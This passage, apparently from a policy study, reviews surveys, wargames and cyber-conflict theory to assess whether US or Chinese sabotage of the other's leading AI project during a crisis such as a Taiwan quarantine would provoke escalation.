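| No rival hacking, cyber options | 57 | 35 | 7 | 30 |
| No rival hacking, no cyber options | 28 | 67 | 5 | 41 |

Only 20 of the 400 people wanted to escalate. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber options are not associated with escalation and can give leaders a way out of a crisis. When the rival was not hacking, 57 people with cyber options chose to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them. When the rival was hacking, the figures were 41 and 44, a difference that could easily be chance. A victim of AI sabotage would be in the second situation, where having cyber options did not make people more likely to de-escalate.

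The second measure is more favourable to cyber options. When the rival was already hacking, 29 participants with cyber options chose an above-average level of coercion, compared with 48 participants without them. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. Some participants evidently used hacking in place of something harsher. A few, for example, compromised the personal data of the rival's military personnel instead of sending ships and aircraft to test its defences.

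When participants escalated, they used cyber tools less often if the rival was hacking too. Jensen and Valeriano counted cyber tools in 6 of 35 escalatory choices when the rival was hacking, compared with 11 of 21 when it was not. They think participants expected a rival that was active in cyberspace to be better at blunting a cyber response. A government that had just discovered sabotage in its main AI project might reason the same way and respond with another tool.

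Escalation was also too rare in the experiment to show much about whether cyber options affect it. Twelve of the 200 people with cyber options wanted to escalate, compared with eight of the 200 without them. The experiment would have needed more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling in the share who wanted to escalate, from 5% to 10%.

### An objection to the design

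Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises*, argues that the research cannot support the claim that cyber options calm a crisis. He works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, and argues more broadly that cyber operations are more dangerous in a crisis than outside one. He objects that Jensen and Valeriano decided for themselves which options were de-escalatory, then observed that people who wanted to de-escalate picked those options. Their research never had anyone playing the other side react to a hack, so the results show what the hacker meant by it but not how the victim took it. Jensen and Valeriano had acknowledged this gap, writing that the question remained "how the opposition is likely to perceive these moves".

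Fischerkeller also points out that participants chose their general posture before they saw any response options. The cyber options therefore can't explain the most striking result, that 57 people in one group wanted to de-escalate compared with 28 in another, unless participants had already seen hints of those options in their packets.

The second measure avoids this problem because participants chose their actions after seeing the list. But it depends on the scoring, which gives each cyber option the same escalation score as a conventional counterpart. If stolen data would anger Purple more than a naval patrol would, the 29 participants might have provoked it more than the 48 did.

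The experiment is decent evidence that people who have a cyber option will often choose it over something they consider harsher. That bears on a government deciding whether to hack, and much less on one that has just been hacked. None of the evidence above shows that cyber options make a crisis worse.

### The same crisis in three countries

Jensen and Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports a survey that put a similar scenario to 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel in the winter of 2018–19. Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, picked by 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis. People were about as willing to escalate whether or not the crisis involved a hack. Americans again used hacking as a substitute. Among those without cyber options, 110 chose a show of military force as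 a proportional response, compared with 66 among those who had cyber options.

Russian respondents were the most likely both to escalate and to de-escalate, and the least likely to respond in proportion. Given such national differences, Chinese respondents may not behave like American ones, and none of the surveys described here included a Chinese sample.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an earlier survey of 800 Mechanical Turk workers, in which 18% preferred escalatory options. The figure has therefore ranged from 5% to 18%, depending on who answered and how researchers framed the choice. These are small minorities, but even a 5% chance that a leader would choose to escalate is serious in a confrontation between nuclear powers.

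### Officials who would not hack first

Six large wargames that the Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 come closer to real decisions. Each had 150 to 200 players, including government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. The adversary, the severity of the crisis and the players varied between games. Schneider compared the games afterwards in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*.

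In five of the six games, players launched cyber attacks only after someone had carried out destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to hack, and repeatedly said that cyber attacks could "lead to nuclear war".

In the six games, the American ("blue") team never chose to respond to cyber attacks, even though some of those attacks had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about the attacker's identity can't explain this, because the organisers told players who had attacked them. One player said that cyber was "different psychologically".

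The two findings have opposite implications for AI sabotage. Fear of escalation can itself produce a peaceful record. Players in the six games held back from cyber attacks because they thought hacking was dangerous. In five of the games, bombs fell before the players launched any cyber attacks, so those attacks could not have caused the first use of force. A historian who treated the games as real events and searched them for hacks that had started a war would conclude that hacking is safe.

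The players expected hacking to cause a nuclear war, but did not retaliate when they were hacked themselves, which suggests that the fear may have been exaggerated. If real governments behave like the players, attackers have been more cautious than they needed to be, and a bolder attack might still go unanswered. The players were American, so the games can't show how far this applies to other countries.

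In the sixth game, by contrast, the player leading the blue team adopted a strategy of "escalate to dominate". Blue hacked domestic and military targets early, then started a wider war with a large conventional offensive, without waiting for the victim to retaliate. One player's appetite for risk was enough to change the outcome, which casts doubt on any forecast based on how officials behave on average.

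A separate series of games did involve the United States and China. *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises* (Fischerkeller, 2021) describes eight games in which players chose cyber, military and diplomatic action cards and an umpire rolled dice to decide whether the actions worked. Both sides were less aggressive than expected. The Monkey Cage also reports that players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. The designers drew no conclusion about why players were cautious, and the choices of people playing Chinese leaders may mostly reflect their assumptions about such leaders.

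### Games about hacking nuclear command systems

A nuclear command system is the target in these experiments most similar to an AI project that a government considers vital, because losing either could leave a state at its rival's mercy. Many analysts worry that a government afraid of losing its command system would fire its missiles while it still could. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that much of this literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about how leaders would respond.

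*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested the idea with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

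Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team could hack and disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour could hack and disable the team's. They described both hacks as very likely to work, though for an uncertain length of time. They made the hacks more powerful than real ones would probably be, so that a finding of no effect would be more convincing.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did. The rate was 21% among teams that could hack the neighbour and had no known weakness of their own, 11% among teams that could hack the neighbour but had a known weakness, and zero among teams that could not hack the neighbour. Only about ten teams in all used nuclear weapons, so the exact rates are uncertain.

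Being vulnerable to hacking mostly made players more careful. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, and in their plans, no teams cited fear of being hacked as a reason for nuclear use. If this carries over to AI, a state that discovers a weakness in its main project might become more cautious rather than attack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because hacking an AI laboratory, unlike hacking a command system, does not make it harder for the victim to use nuclear weapons.

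The greater danger came from teams that trusted their hack too much. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with a hack but no weakness used the hack, as did 92% of teams with both. Just over 30% of teams without a hack still wrote one into their plans. Having a hack also encouraged wider attacks. Forty-three teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 19 of them combined hacking with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned such a campaign without hacking.

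These players were much more willing to hack than those at the Naval War College had been. Even in the first scenario, 40% of teams planned cyber attacks on military targets. So people in a crisis don't always fear hacking as the earlier players did, and they may overcome that fear when they have a promising tool and a valuable target, as a government with secret access to its rival's AI project would.

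Many players chose the hack because they considered it covert and less escalatory than the alternatives. But one team that feared such a hack ordered its commanders to launch nuclear weapons if an attack on its command system succeeded. No team faced a live opponent, so one team's hack could not trigger another's launch order. In a real crisis, a side that chose the hack to limit escalation could inadvertently trigger a nuclear launch.

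### A deadly hack while China quarantines Taiwan

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, describes three games about lethal cyber attacks on the United States. CSIS ran them in 2025, a year before its exercise with members of Congress. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet members.

In the China game, Beijing quarantined Taiwan and disrupted American military communications. As Washington mobilised, a cyber attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people, some of whom died. Intelligence agencies had low confidence about who was responsible, but thought China wanted to distract the United States from a likely invasion.

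The players disagreed about how to respond. One wanted to hit China hard "in the cyber world" and go no further. Others feared that Beijing would see an attack on infrastructure in China as disproportionate and move straight to military conflict. The player acting as director of the National Security Agency doubted that the United States was at war, while the one acting as chief of staff called the poisoning an act of war, especially when combined with events around Taiwan.

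Uncertainty about who had attacked the water plant slowed the players' response, but Harding and colleagues observed that China's move against Taiwan seemed to quieten those questions. This supports the concern that a government would more readily blame its opponent for sabotage discovered during a confrontation. Taiwan also dominated the discussion, with 50 mentions in the transcript compared with 11 for Chicago. Many players recommended damaging China's military capabilities and protecting Taiwan, so it is hard to tell which of their proposals were retaliation for the hack.

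Players were far more willing to use force against Iran, in a scenario where it had killed thousands of Americans by breaching the Hoover Dam. They immediately favoured a strong military response, and used the word "kinetic" 20 times, compared with six in the China game and two in a game about a Russian attack on the power grid. But the Iran game combined the most deaths, the surest attribution and the weakest opponent, and Harding and colleagues want to run more games to separate these factors. They expect fear of rapid escalation to restrain Washington more against a near-equal such as China.

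That would make AI sabotage between the United States and China look safer, particularly since it would be less likely to kill anyone. But the players could treat Chicago as secondary because losing a water plant did not threaten the country's place in the world. They never had to weigh the loss of something they thought would decide the rivalry.

### From participants to leaders

Surveys of the public are relevant to whether states go to war only if leaders pay attention to public opinion. Hedgecock and Sukin cite research suggesting that public support can encourage governments to fight and opposition can restrain them. In a recent conjoint experiment by Sukin, Americans preferred cyber attacks to every other type of weapon, even when the expected casualties and effectiveness were the same. An American president who wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI project would probably meet little public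 resistance beforehand, whatever the risk of Chinese retaliation.

The victims in these games were American, so the games provide some evidence of how Washington might respond to Chinese sabotage, but very little of how Beijing would respond to American sabotage. Whether Chinese leaders would show the same restraint as the Americans depends on what caused it, and Schneider offers two possible explanations. One is that Americans may tolerate cyber attacks because they have superior conventional and nuclear forces to fall back on. China could not count on that advantage against the United States, so its leaders might feel less able to let an attack pass. The other is that hacking may not trigger the gut reaction that people have to physical threats, in which case Chinese leaders would presumably react the same way.

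Even in Washington, the restraint Schneider observed might not extend to AI. The United States can tolerate a damaged power grid because it would still have the stronger military. That advantage would be less reassuring to a president who believed that whoever won the AI race could make US forces obsolete.

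## Cyber conflict as a contest between intelligence services

The surveys and wargames suggest that people react more calmly to a hack than to a bomb, but they don't show why. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent 2018 and 2019 as a visiting scholar at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, thinks most hacking is a kind of spying and that states are used to being spied on. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), he argues that theories of war are therefore a poor guide to most of what happens in cyberspace. If he is right, the risk that sabotaging an AI project would lead to escalation depends on whether the victim would see it as something spies do.

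### What spies compete over

Rovner lists five activities that make up an intelligence contest. Rival states try to collect more and better information about each other. They exploit what they collect, for instance by copying a stolen weapon design. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances. They sabotage each other's capabilities. Finally, they place agents or software in advance so they can keep collecting intelligence if war comes. Each side also protects its own secrets and feeds the other false information.

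A military contest is a test of physical strength, which governments often display to rivals by holding exercises. A war can end when both sides agree about who is stronger. In an intelligence contest, success means keeping the other side uninformed. The contest has no natural end point, and it is rarely clear who is ahead.

Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, gives several reasons why contests between intelligence services seldom lead to war. One is that nobody would believe a threat to use violence to stop espionage, which probably explains why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Rival services also develop tacit "rules of the game". In the Cold War, Soviet and American officers expected harsh treatment from each other but left family members alone. A service that breaks such a rule may cause diplomatic damage that outweighs the value of any secret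 it gains. Covert action can also give rivals a way to compete when they fear open war.

These reasons fit spying better than sabotage. Rovner's examples of sabotage, such as the attack on Iran's enrichment plant and an alleged Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, involve regional powers. He found the great powers only preparing to sabotage one another, and he suggests that the risks may explain why they had gone no further. Sabotage of a Chinese or American AI project by the other country would therefore go beyond the practice he describes.

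It is also unclear whether his definition covers such an attack. In 2019 he wrote of disabling an adversary's "capabilities", which would include an AI laboratory. In his essay for a 2020 debate in the *Texas National Security Review* (Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, *Policy Roundtable*), he wrote of disabling an adversary's "intelligence capabilities", which would include a laboratory only if its work served the spy agencies. But the same essay still uses the enrichment plant and Saudi Aramco as examples.

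Rovner makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which he says would risk a "ferocious response" because they threaten civilians. Little evidence supports this. Ukraine did not use force against Russia over the 2015 attack on its power grid, though Ukraine was much weaker. The American teams in the Naval War College games never retaliated for cyber attacks.

### Deception restrains the attacker

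Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained why attackers show restraint in a 2015 article, *Weaving Tangled Webs*. Hacking depends on deception, because malware has to pass for trusted software and an intruder for a legitimate user. Discovery could ruin the mission or bring retaliation, so covert attackers have to hold back against complex targets. Defenders can use deception too. An AI laboratory, for example, might leave a doctored model for thieves to find.

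In the roundtable, Lindsay adds that hackers have the advantage when an intrusion is easy to plan and failure has minor consequences. They lose that advantage when the target is politically sensitive and technically complex. The culprit is also easier to identify if only one or two states have the necessary skill and the circumstances point to one of them. Both disadvantages apply to attacks on a leading AI project caught up in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Lindsay's reasoning gives attackers grounds to avoid such a target, but much less reason to expect a victim that discovers an attack to tolerate it.

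In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) extends the argument to cybersecurity as a whole. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, finds it convincing for sophisticated state operations but objects that many damaging attacks barely use deception. He borrows the researcher Daniel Moore's distinction between "presence-based" attacks, which need hidden access, and "event-based" attacks, which work more like firing a weapon. Flooding an AI company's servers with traffic would be event-based, and the need to stay hidden would do little to restrain attacks of that kind.

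### Why rivals may keep each other's secrets

Sometimes a victim knows exactly what happened and says nothing. *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) explains this by examining how great powers have secretly joined foreign wars since the First World War. For example, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea, and Washington knew but did not tell the public. Carson found that most attempts at concealment fail to fool the other side and mainly keep the public from knowing, according to *Covert Wars, To What End?* in War on the Rocks.

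Carson thinks this silence limits war by protecting leaders from hawks at home, who cannot demand revenge for something they have not heard about, and by letting each government show restraint. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, explains that a state gives something up by intervening covertly, which signals that it wants to keep the conflict limited. A rival that finds out but passes up the chance to embarrass that state sends the same signal. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides rarely discuss it. Even after the press has exposed an intervention, as with Russian forces in eastern Ukraine, refusing to acknowledge it can help contain a war.

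The same could happen with AI. If American engineers found Chinese code in a training system, the White House might prefer to have them remove it quietly. But the company, its contractors and any security firm it hired would also have to stay silent. Governments can control what these firms disclose less easily than they can control military reports from a distant war.

Carson's cases also differ from AI sabotage in what the victim stood to lose. Soviet pilots in Korea made the war harder for American forces, but they did not attack the United States itself or threaten its position as a great power. A victim that lost its most important AI project might see the attacker's secrecy as an attempt to win unnoticed rather than as restraint. Carson does not claim his theory is the only explanation of secrecy, even in the wars he studied.

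### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Secrecy also limits what hackers can achieve. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), describes hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly enters an adversary's system and turns it against its owner. This costs less than using force and carries less risk of escalation, but it makes the attacker trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effects.
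- Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets.
- Control is the attacker's command of the hacked system and of the effects produced through it.

The trade-offs follow from what hackers have to do. They must find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it and extend their access without being noticed, and then make the system do what they want. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and the victim is more likely to catch them, which leaves them with less control.

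Attackers who want to do more harm, or increase an operation's intensity, need access to more machines or more sensitive ones, which gives defenders more chances to notice them. They can reduce that risk by preparing for longer, but this slows the operation. Attackers who want tight control have to learn the system thoroughly and limit how far the damage spreads, so they lose both speed and intensity. An attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control, and increasing two together causes a double loss in the third.

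Lennart Maschmeyer used interviews, leaked emails and forensic reports to test the theory on five cyber operations against Ukraine attributed to Russian-sponsored hackers. Four of them show the pattern and some of its limits.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election computers, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, over within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout, over within 6 hours |
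| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption, over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with unintended damage |

NotPetya fits the theory best, because its makers reached the most victims after only six months of work but lost control of the malware. The 2016 attack fits less well, because the hackers took the longest and still controlled the outcome poorly. Maschmeyer can attribute this to the severity of the effects they sought, but that explanation is hard to disprove with only five cases. The five operations are stronger evidence that sabotage by hacking is difficult than that speed, intensity and control always trade off as the theory predicts.

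Maschmeyer (2022) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Suppose a government believes that its rival will complete a decisive AI system in six months. A fast and severe attack would be hard to control, so the malware might fail or spread to hospitals and banks that use the same cloud company. A fast and precise attack would probably do little damage. A severe and precise attack would have the best chance of stopping the project without side effects, but it might take years, as Stuxnet did.

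A government could avoid some of this delay by breaking in years ahead, at the risk of losing its access or being discovered in the meantime.

Better tools could also ease the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer's argument assumes that other things are equal, so an attacker whose skills improve might gain all three together. Healey disputed the conclusion that cyber operations have limited utility in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). In his 2026 review, he reports that AI is making software flaws easier to find. The gap between the first report of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. That shortens the break-in, but saboteurs would still have to learn how a particular project trains its models and how its staff would notice a fault.

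Even a successful operation may only slow the project. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. A delay might satisfy a state that only wanted more time, but not one that believed it had to stop the project.

### Small gains that add up

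Erosion may still change the balance of power if it continues long enough. This is the central claim of cyber persistence theory, which Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed. They start from the fact that computer networks keep every state in constant contact with its rivals. The networks are full of weaknesses, but they also recover well, so states can exploit them without much fear of destroying the system they all use. Each state therefore has to keep finding its rivals' weaknesses and fixing its own, because a state that waits for an attack will fall behind.

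In the roundtable, Fischerkeller and Harknett describe the typical result as a "cyber fait accompli", in which the attacker takes a limited gain and keeps it because the victim does not notice, cannot respond or chooses not to. One such gain matters little, but a campaign of them can shift power. They cite Chinese theft from hundreds or even thousands of companies, and North Korean hacking, which a United Nations panel estimated had raised $2 billion for the country's weapons programmes by 2019. The money helped the regime withstand sanctions meant to stop those programmes.

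Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have learned by experiment that they can make these gains without provoking armed retaliation, so each state has a reason to stay below the level that would justify retaliation. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this tacit arrangement "agreed competition". Rovner, Gartzke and Lindsay also expect hacking to stay below the threshold of war, but to bring only limited gains.

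Persistence theory makes AI sabotage look more attractive than Maschmeyer's theory does. A year of minor faults and delays might cause a laboratory to lose its lead even if no single incident justified retaliation. But the victim may decide that the incidents together justify it. Rovner notes that there is no formula for when irritation becomes intolerable, and the attacker might discover the limit only by exceeding it.

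The theory is also a weak guide to a confrontation over Taiwan, because Fischerkeller and Harknett base it on the behaviour of states that are not already in a militarized crisis or armed conflict. US Cyber Command adopted a matching doctrine, "persistent engagement", in 2018. Lindsay warns that a young military command has reasons to favour a doctrine under which it can achieve important results on its own, much as the US Air Force once favoured strategic bombing. His warning doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to examine claims of strategic success carefully.

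### Objections to the comparison with spying

The contributors to the 2020 roundtable split almost evenly on whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. Michael Warner, the historian of US Cyber Command, argued that it has become more than that. Secrecy used to keep intelligence work small, because involving more people made a leak more likely. Hackers can now reach millions of people and machines at once. Warner also thinks the serious contests are ideological, and that states can use cyberspace to threaten assets "that a rival regime cannot afford to lose". He compares the result to a cold war, which could become a real war but does not have to.

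Rovner and Lindsay reply that a larger intelligence contest is still an intelligence contest. That may be true by definition, but Warner's point about assets matters more for AI. States can tolerate espionage partly because any one secret is rarely vital, but an AI project on which a government had staked its future would be vital.

Nina Kollars, of the Naval War College, objected that the debate gave states too large a role. Private companies own most of the networks and much of the data, and amateurs can cause disruption large enough to look like the work of a state. Three American students built the software behind one of the largest attacks of 2016 to gain an edge in hosting Minecraft games. Private companies also build the leading American AI systems. These companies are not party to any understanding between Chinese and American spies, and one of them might expose an intrusion that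 both governments would rather keep quiet.

Chesney and Smeets's 2023 book *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* grew out of the same debate and added views from outside the United States. One chapter is by Lyu Jinghua, a retired officer of China's People's Liberation Army. According to a review of the book from Air University Press, Lyu presents Chinese cyber operations as a defence of the country's ideology. Lyu considers it legitimate to use them to help China grow, as long as they do not physically destroy an adversary's assets. The reviewer contrasts this with the view that stealing companies' intellectual property does as much harm as a physical attack.

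If Lyu's view is common in Beijing, the two countries disagree even about theft, the most familiar part of the contest. A Chinese official might regard copying an American model as fair but wrecking a Chinese one as an attack. Lyu's focus on physical destruction is a standard for what China may do to others, and Beijing need not apply it to what others do to China. Beijing might therefore not tolerate a corrupted training run, even though it breaks no machinery.

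Lyu also writes that when the American security firm Mandiant published research on Chinese hacking, China saw it as an ideological attack because the US government had funded the work. Similarly, if an American AI company publicly accused China of sabotage, Beijing might assume that Washington had chosen to escalate.

In an earlier essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Lyu wrote that China had built its cyber capabilities in response to other countries, especially the United States and Russia, and that its views on cyber warfare were consistent with its military strategy. This is one former officer's interpretation, but it gives little support to the idea that Beijing treats hacking purely as intelligence work.

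### A prediction or only a label

Rovner's argument can become circular. If analysts call hacking an intelligence contest when it stays peaceful and a military attack when it leads to war, no outcome can prove the theory wrong, and a president cannot use it to predict what will happen next. RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* also finds it unclear how much the term "intelligence contest" adds to our understanding of cyber operations, though it prefers the term to "cyber war".

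To make a real prediction, an analyst would have to classify an operation before seeing the response. Rovner's work makes this possible in some cases. Stealing a model's weights is espionage, so he would predict no military retaliation. An attack on infrastructure that killed many civilians would fall outside the intelligence contest. Secret sabotage of an AI project lies between these cases, and an analyst cannot classify it from his definition alone.

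Rovner also wrote that if rules of the game were taking hold, damaging attacks would become rare, hackers would leave some kinds of target alone, and states would stop using malware they could not control. The war in Ukraine shows little sign of these changes. RUSI reports that Russia used at least nine new families of data-destroying malware there, and that many of the capabilities it deployed reappeared in at least 25 other countries. War is not a fair test of peacetime rules, but the Ukrainian case suggests that any such rules may weaken when states most need them.

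States may tolerate hacking because it does little harm or because it is accepted practice among spies. Past hacks have rarely led to escalation, but nearly all were both bloodless and familiar, so they fit either explanation. Sabotage of a vital AI project would probably be bloodless but unfamiliar between great powers, so the record does not show how the victim would respond.

### What would put AI sabotage outside the contest

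Sabotage that killed people would be the clearest departure from an intelligence contest, because Rovner makes an exception for harm to civilians and deaths raised support for retaliation in the surveys. Sabotage could cause deaths if it hit the power plant that supplies a data centre.

Lasting damage is a less reliable sign that a cyber operation will escalate. NotPetya permanently destroyed data around the world and drew no military response, perhaps because companies could replace what they had lost. An AI laboratory could also rebuild a ruined model, but it might not recover its lead.

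Public exposure would end the silence that Carson thinks helps leaders avoid a fight, but exposure alone has not caused a war. When the theft of American federal personnel records became public in 2015, the United States did not use force. Exposure would matter more if the public also learned that the country had lost something vital, because leaders would then find it harder to play the incident down.

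A change in the balance of power is the hardest to judge. Rovner counts theft that narrows a military gap as a normal part of the contest, and persistence theorists expect hacking to shift power over time. Both describe change slow enough for the victim to adjust. A single operation that ended a rival's bid for AI dominance would change the balance suddenly, and neither Rovner nor the persistence theorists have a comparable case to draw on. A saboteur could stay closer to accepted practice by causing only small delays, but these probably wouldn't stop the project.

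## Why cyber operations may be more dangerous in a military crisis

Nearly all the evidence of restraint comes from periods when neither side expected a war with the other. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis agree that states have not answered hacking with force and that there are good theoretical reasons for this. But they think those reasons hold only if "the next few decades generally resemble the past few", a condition that a war scare between Washington and Beijing would not meet.

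### Four mechanisms

Healey and Jervis describe four ways hacking and armed conflict can affect each other. Which one applies depends on relations between the two countries at the time.

| Mechanism | When it operates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or both sides strongly want to limit the conflict | Governments hack instead of using force |
| Spark | Hostility in cyberspace is already high | A hack causes a crisis, which may lead to force |
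| Pull out the big guns | Crises over other issues are frequent | The threat of war makes governments hack more aggressively |
| Escalation inversion | An acute crisis in which war seems likely | Governments hack early, which starts or speeds up the war |

Pressure release, the idea that hacking gives leaders a bloodless way to act, explains the record so far. It can also work during a crisis, as long as both governments are determined to keep the conflict small.

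One argument is that cyber operations could spark a crisis because states are hacking each other more aggressively as their economies come to depend on networks. The central US military cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Hackers also began using old techniques more boldly. In 2008, foreign spies broke into both US presidential campaigns and kept what they found to themselves, but in 2016 Russia published stolen emails to influence the election. This is the least convincing of the four mechanisms. Staff numbers measure effort rather than danger, and decades of worsening hacks have not yet caused a military crisis between major powers.

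The "big guns" mechanism starts outside cyberspace, for instance with a blockade. Borghard and Lonergan argued that governments hold back partly because cyber attacks are unreliable and can lose them sources of intelligence. A government that fears losing a war will care less about these drawbacks. Its victim will be less willing to ignore an attack that is harsher and comes at a worse time. Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder have made the related argument that the major powers have mostly avoided attacking each other by any means since 1991, so restraint in cyberspace may come from that wider peace rather than from anything special about hacking. The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict restraint in the decades since 1991.

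### Why surprise rewards early use

In the escalation inversion, the qualities that make hacking fairly safe in peacetime make it tempting when war is near. Once a crisis begins, defenders search their networks harder, so an attacker who expects war may have to use its secret access quickly or lose it. Healey and Jervis compare this to Japan's position in 1941. Japan had torpedoes that worked in shallow harbours, and they were most useful before the Americans learned of them and could prepare.

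James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, said in an interview that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space are "enormous". Each side knows that the other has the same incentives. During the Cold War, both superpowers could detect missile launches and had weapons that would survive a first strike, which gave them some reason to wait. Preparations for a cyberattack are much harder to see than tanks gathering at a border.

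A simple calculation shows when striking early would pay. Suppose a government has access to a rival's military network, and an attack has an 80% chance of success today but only 40% next week. Let *q* be the chance that war will break out even if the government waits, and *V* the value of a successful attack if it does. Let *r* be the chance that attacking today would turn a crisis that would have ended peacefully into a war, and *C* the cost of that war. Attacking today is the better choice if

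0.4 × *q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *r* × *C*

Suppose an unnecessary war would cost ten times as much as a successful attack is worth.

| Leaders' estimate of the chance that the attack would cause a war (*r*) | They should attack today if the chance of war anyway (*q*) is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate one of Healey and Jervis's best points, that believing hacking is safe can make it dangerous. A president who took an estimate of 1% from the peacetime record would attack while war was still unlikely. Healey and Jervis apply the same reasoning to Kreps and Schneider's survey. If Americans react mildly to cyber attacks, a rival may decide it can get away with one.

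The military historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much, because the victim would restore its systems and respond, perhaps with conventional force. Russia's disappointing cyber attacks at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine support his view. Healey and Jervis reply that, for the danger to exist, leaders only have to believe a surprise attack would give them an advantage, and that a failed attack may anger the victim as much as a successful one. That belief could change in China, which has been studying Russia's poor results to work out whether cyber attacks are useful for coercion, according to *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*.

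Leaders may also lose control of the pace of events. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US Navy commanders followed standard procedure and used depth charges against Soviet submarines, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. In a future crisis, many teams of hackers from each country would be working inside the other's networks under rules written before the crisis began.

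The case for striking early is strongest for military targets such as communications and satellites. Sabotaging an AI project would do little to win the first week of a war over Taiwan. But secret access to an AI laboratory is as easy to lose as access to a military target, and a government that had been saving it might use it before defenders shut down the laboratory's systems. The victim would then discover the sabotage during the crisis, when the discovery would be most dangerous.

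### A dataset with no crises in it

Fischerkeller argues that researchers should not apply findings about everyday competition to a militarized crisis. Scholars of war faced the same problem decades ago, when some wanted to know how leaders behave in crises but had a dataset of militarized disputes, in which states threatened, displayed or used force. In 2003, J. Joseph Hewitt compared that dataset with a separate list of crises and found that only 23% of the disputes contained a crisis. Fischerkeller later checked the cyber dataset built by Valeriano, Maness and Jensen and found no crises in any of its disputes.

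If he is right, there are no relevant cases from which to estimate the risk of a military response in a crisis, so the upper bound on that risk is 100%. He appears to have used an early version of the dataset, which ended before the US–Iran confrontation of 2019, but adding that case would barely change the result.

The zero is also evidence against the spark mechanism, because none of the recorded hacks set off a crisis. The peacetime evidence also has some relevance to a crisis. If victims stay calm because nobody has died, the absence of deaths should still have some effect when tensions are high. American players in several of the wargames described earlier showed restraint in a simulated crisis.

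Fischerkeller gives two reasons to expect more unintended escalation in a crisis. First, rivals have no shared understanding of which hacks are acceptable. By 2021, governments had agreed at the United Nations that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but not on how it applies. Second, attackers can't fully predict what their operations will do. A target may be too complex to understand, military and civilian users may share a network, and physical damage can spread, as when an attack on a small local power grid brings down a larger one. A victim that might accept such damage as an accident in calm times would be more suspicious in a crisis. Fischerkeller acknowledges that these are deductions rather than observations.

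### Why a reversible attack may look weak

Attackers can undo some cyberattacks. US military doctrine treats such attacks as less likely to provoke retaliation, and the researchers Max Smeets and Herbert Lin have suggested that they can help coerce an opponent, who knows that giving in will restore what it lost. Suppose China had quarantined Taiwan, and American hackers encrypted the files of a Chinese AI laboratory. Washington could offer the key in return for an end to the quarantine, which would seem to give Beijing an easy way to back down.

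Fischerkeller thinks that Beijing might see weakness instead. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A naval blockade can do this, because once the ships are in position the other side has to choose between running the blockade and turning back. A reversible hack leaves the choice with the attacker, who can still undo it by handing over the key. Beijing might therefore wait for Washington to do so, or conclude that Washington chose a hack because it was afraid to do more, and tighten the quarantine. Fischerkeller considers this especially likely over Taiwan, citing the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy's view that Chinese leaders strongly believe the United States is in decline.

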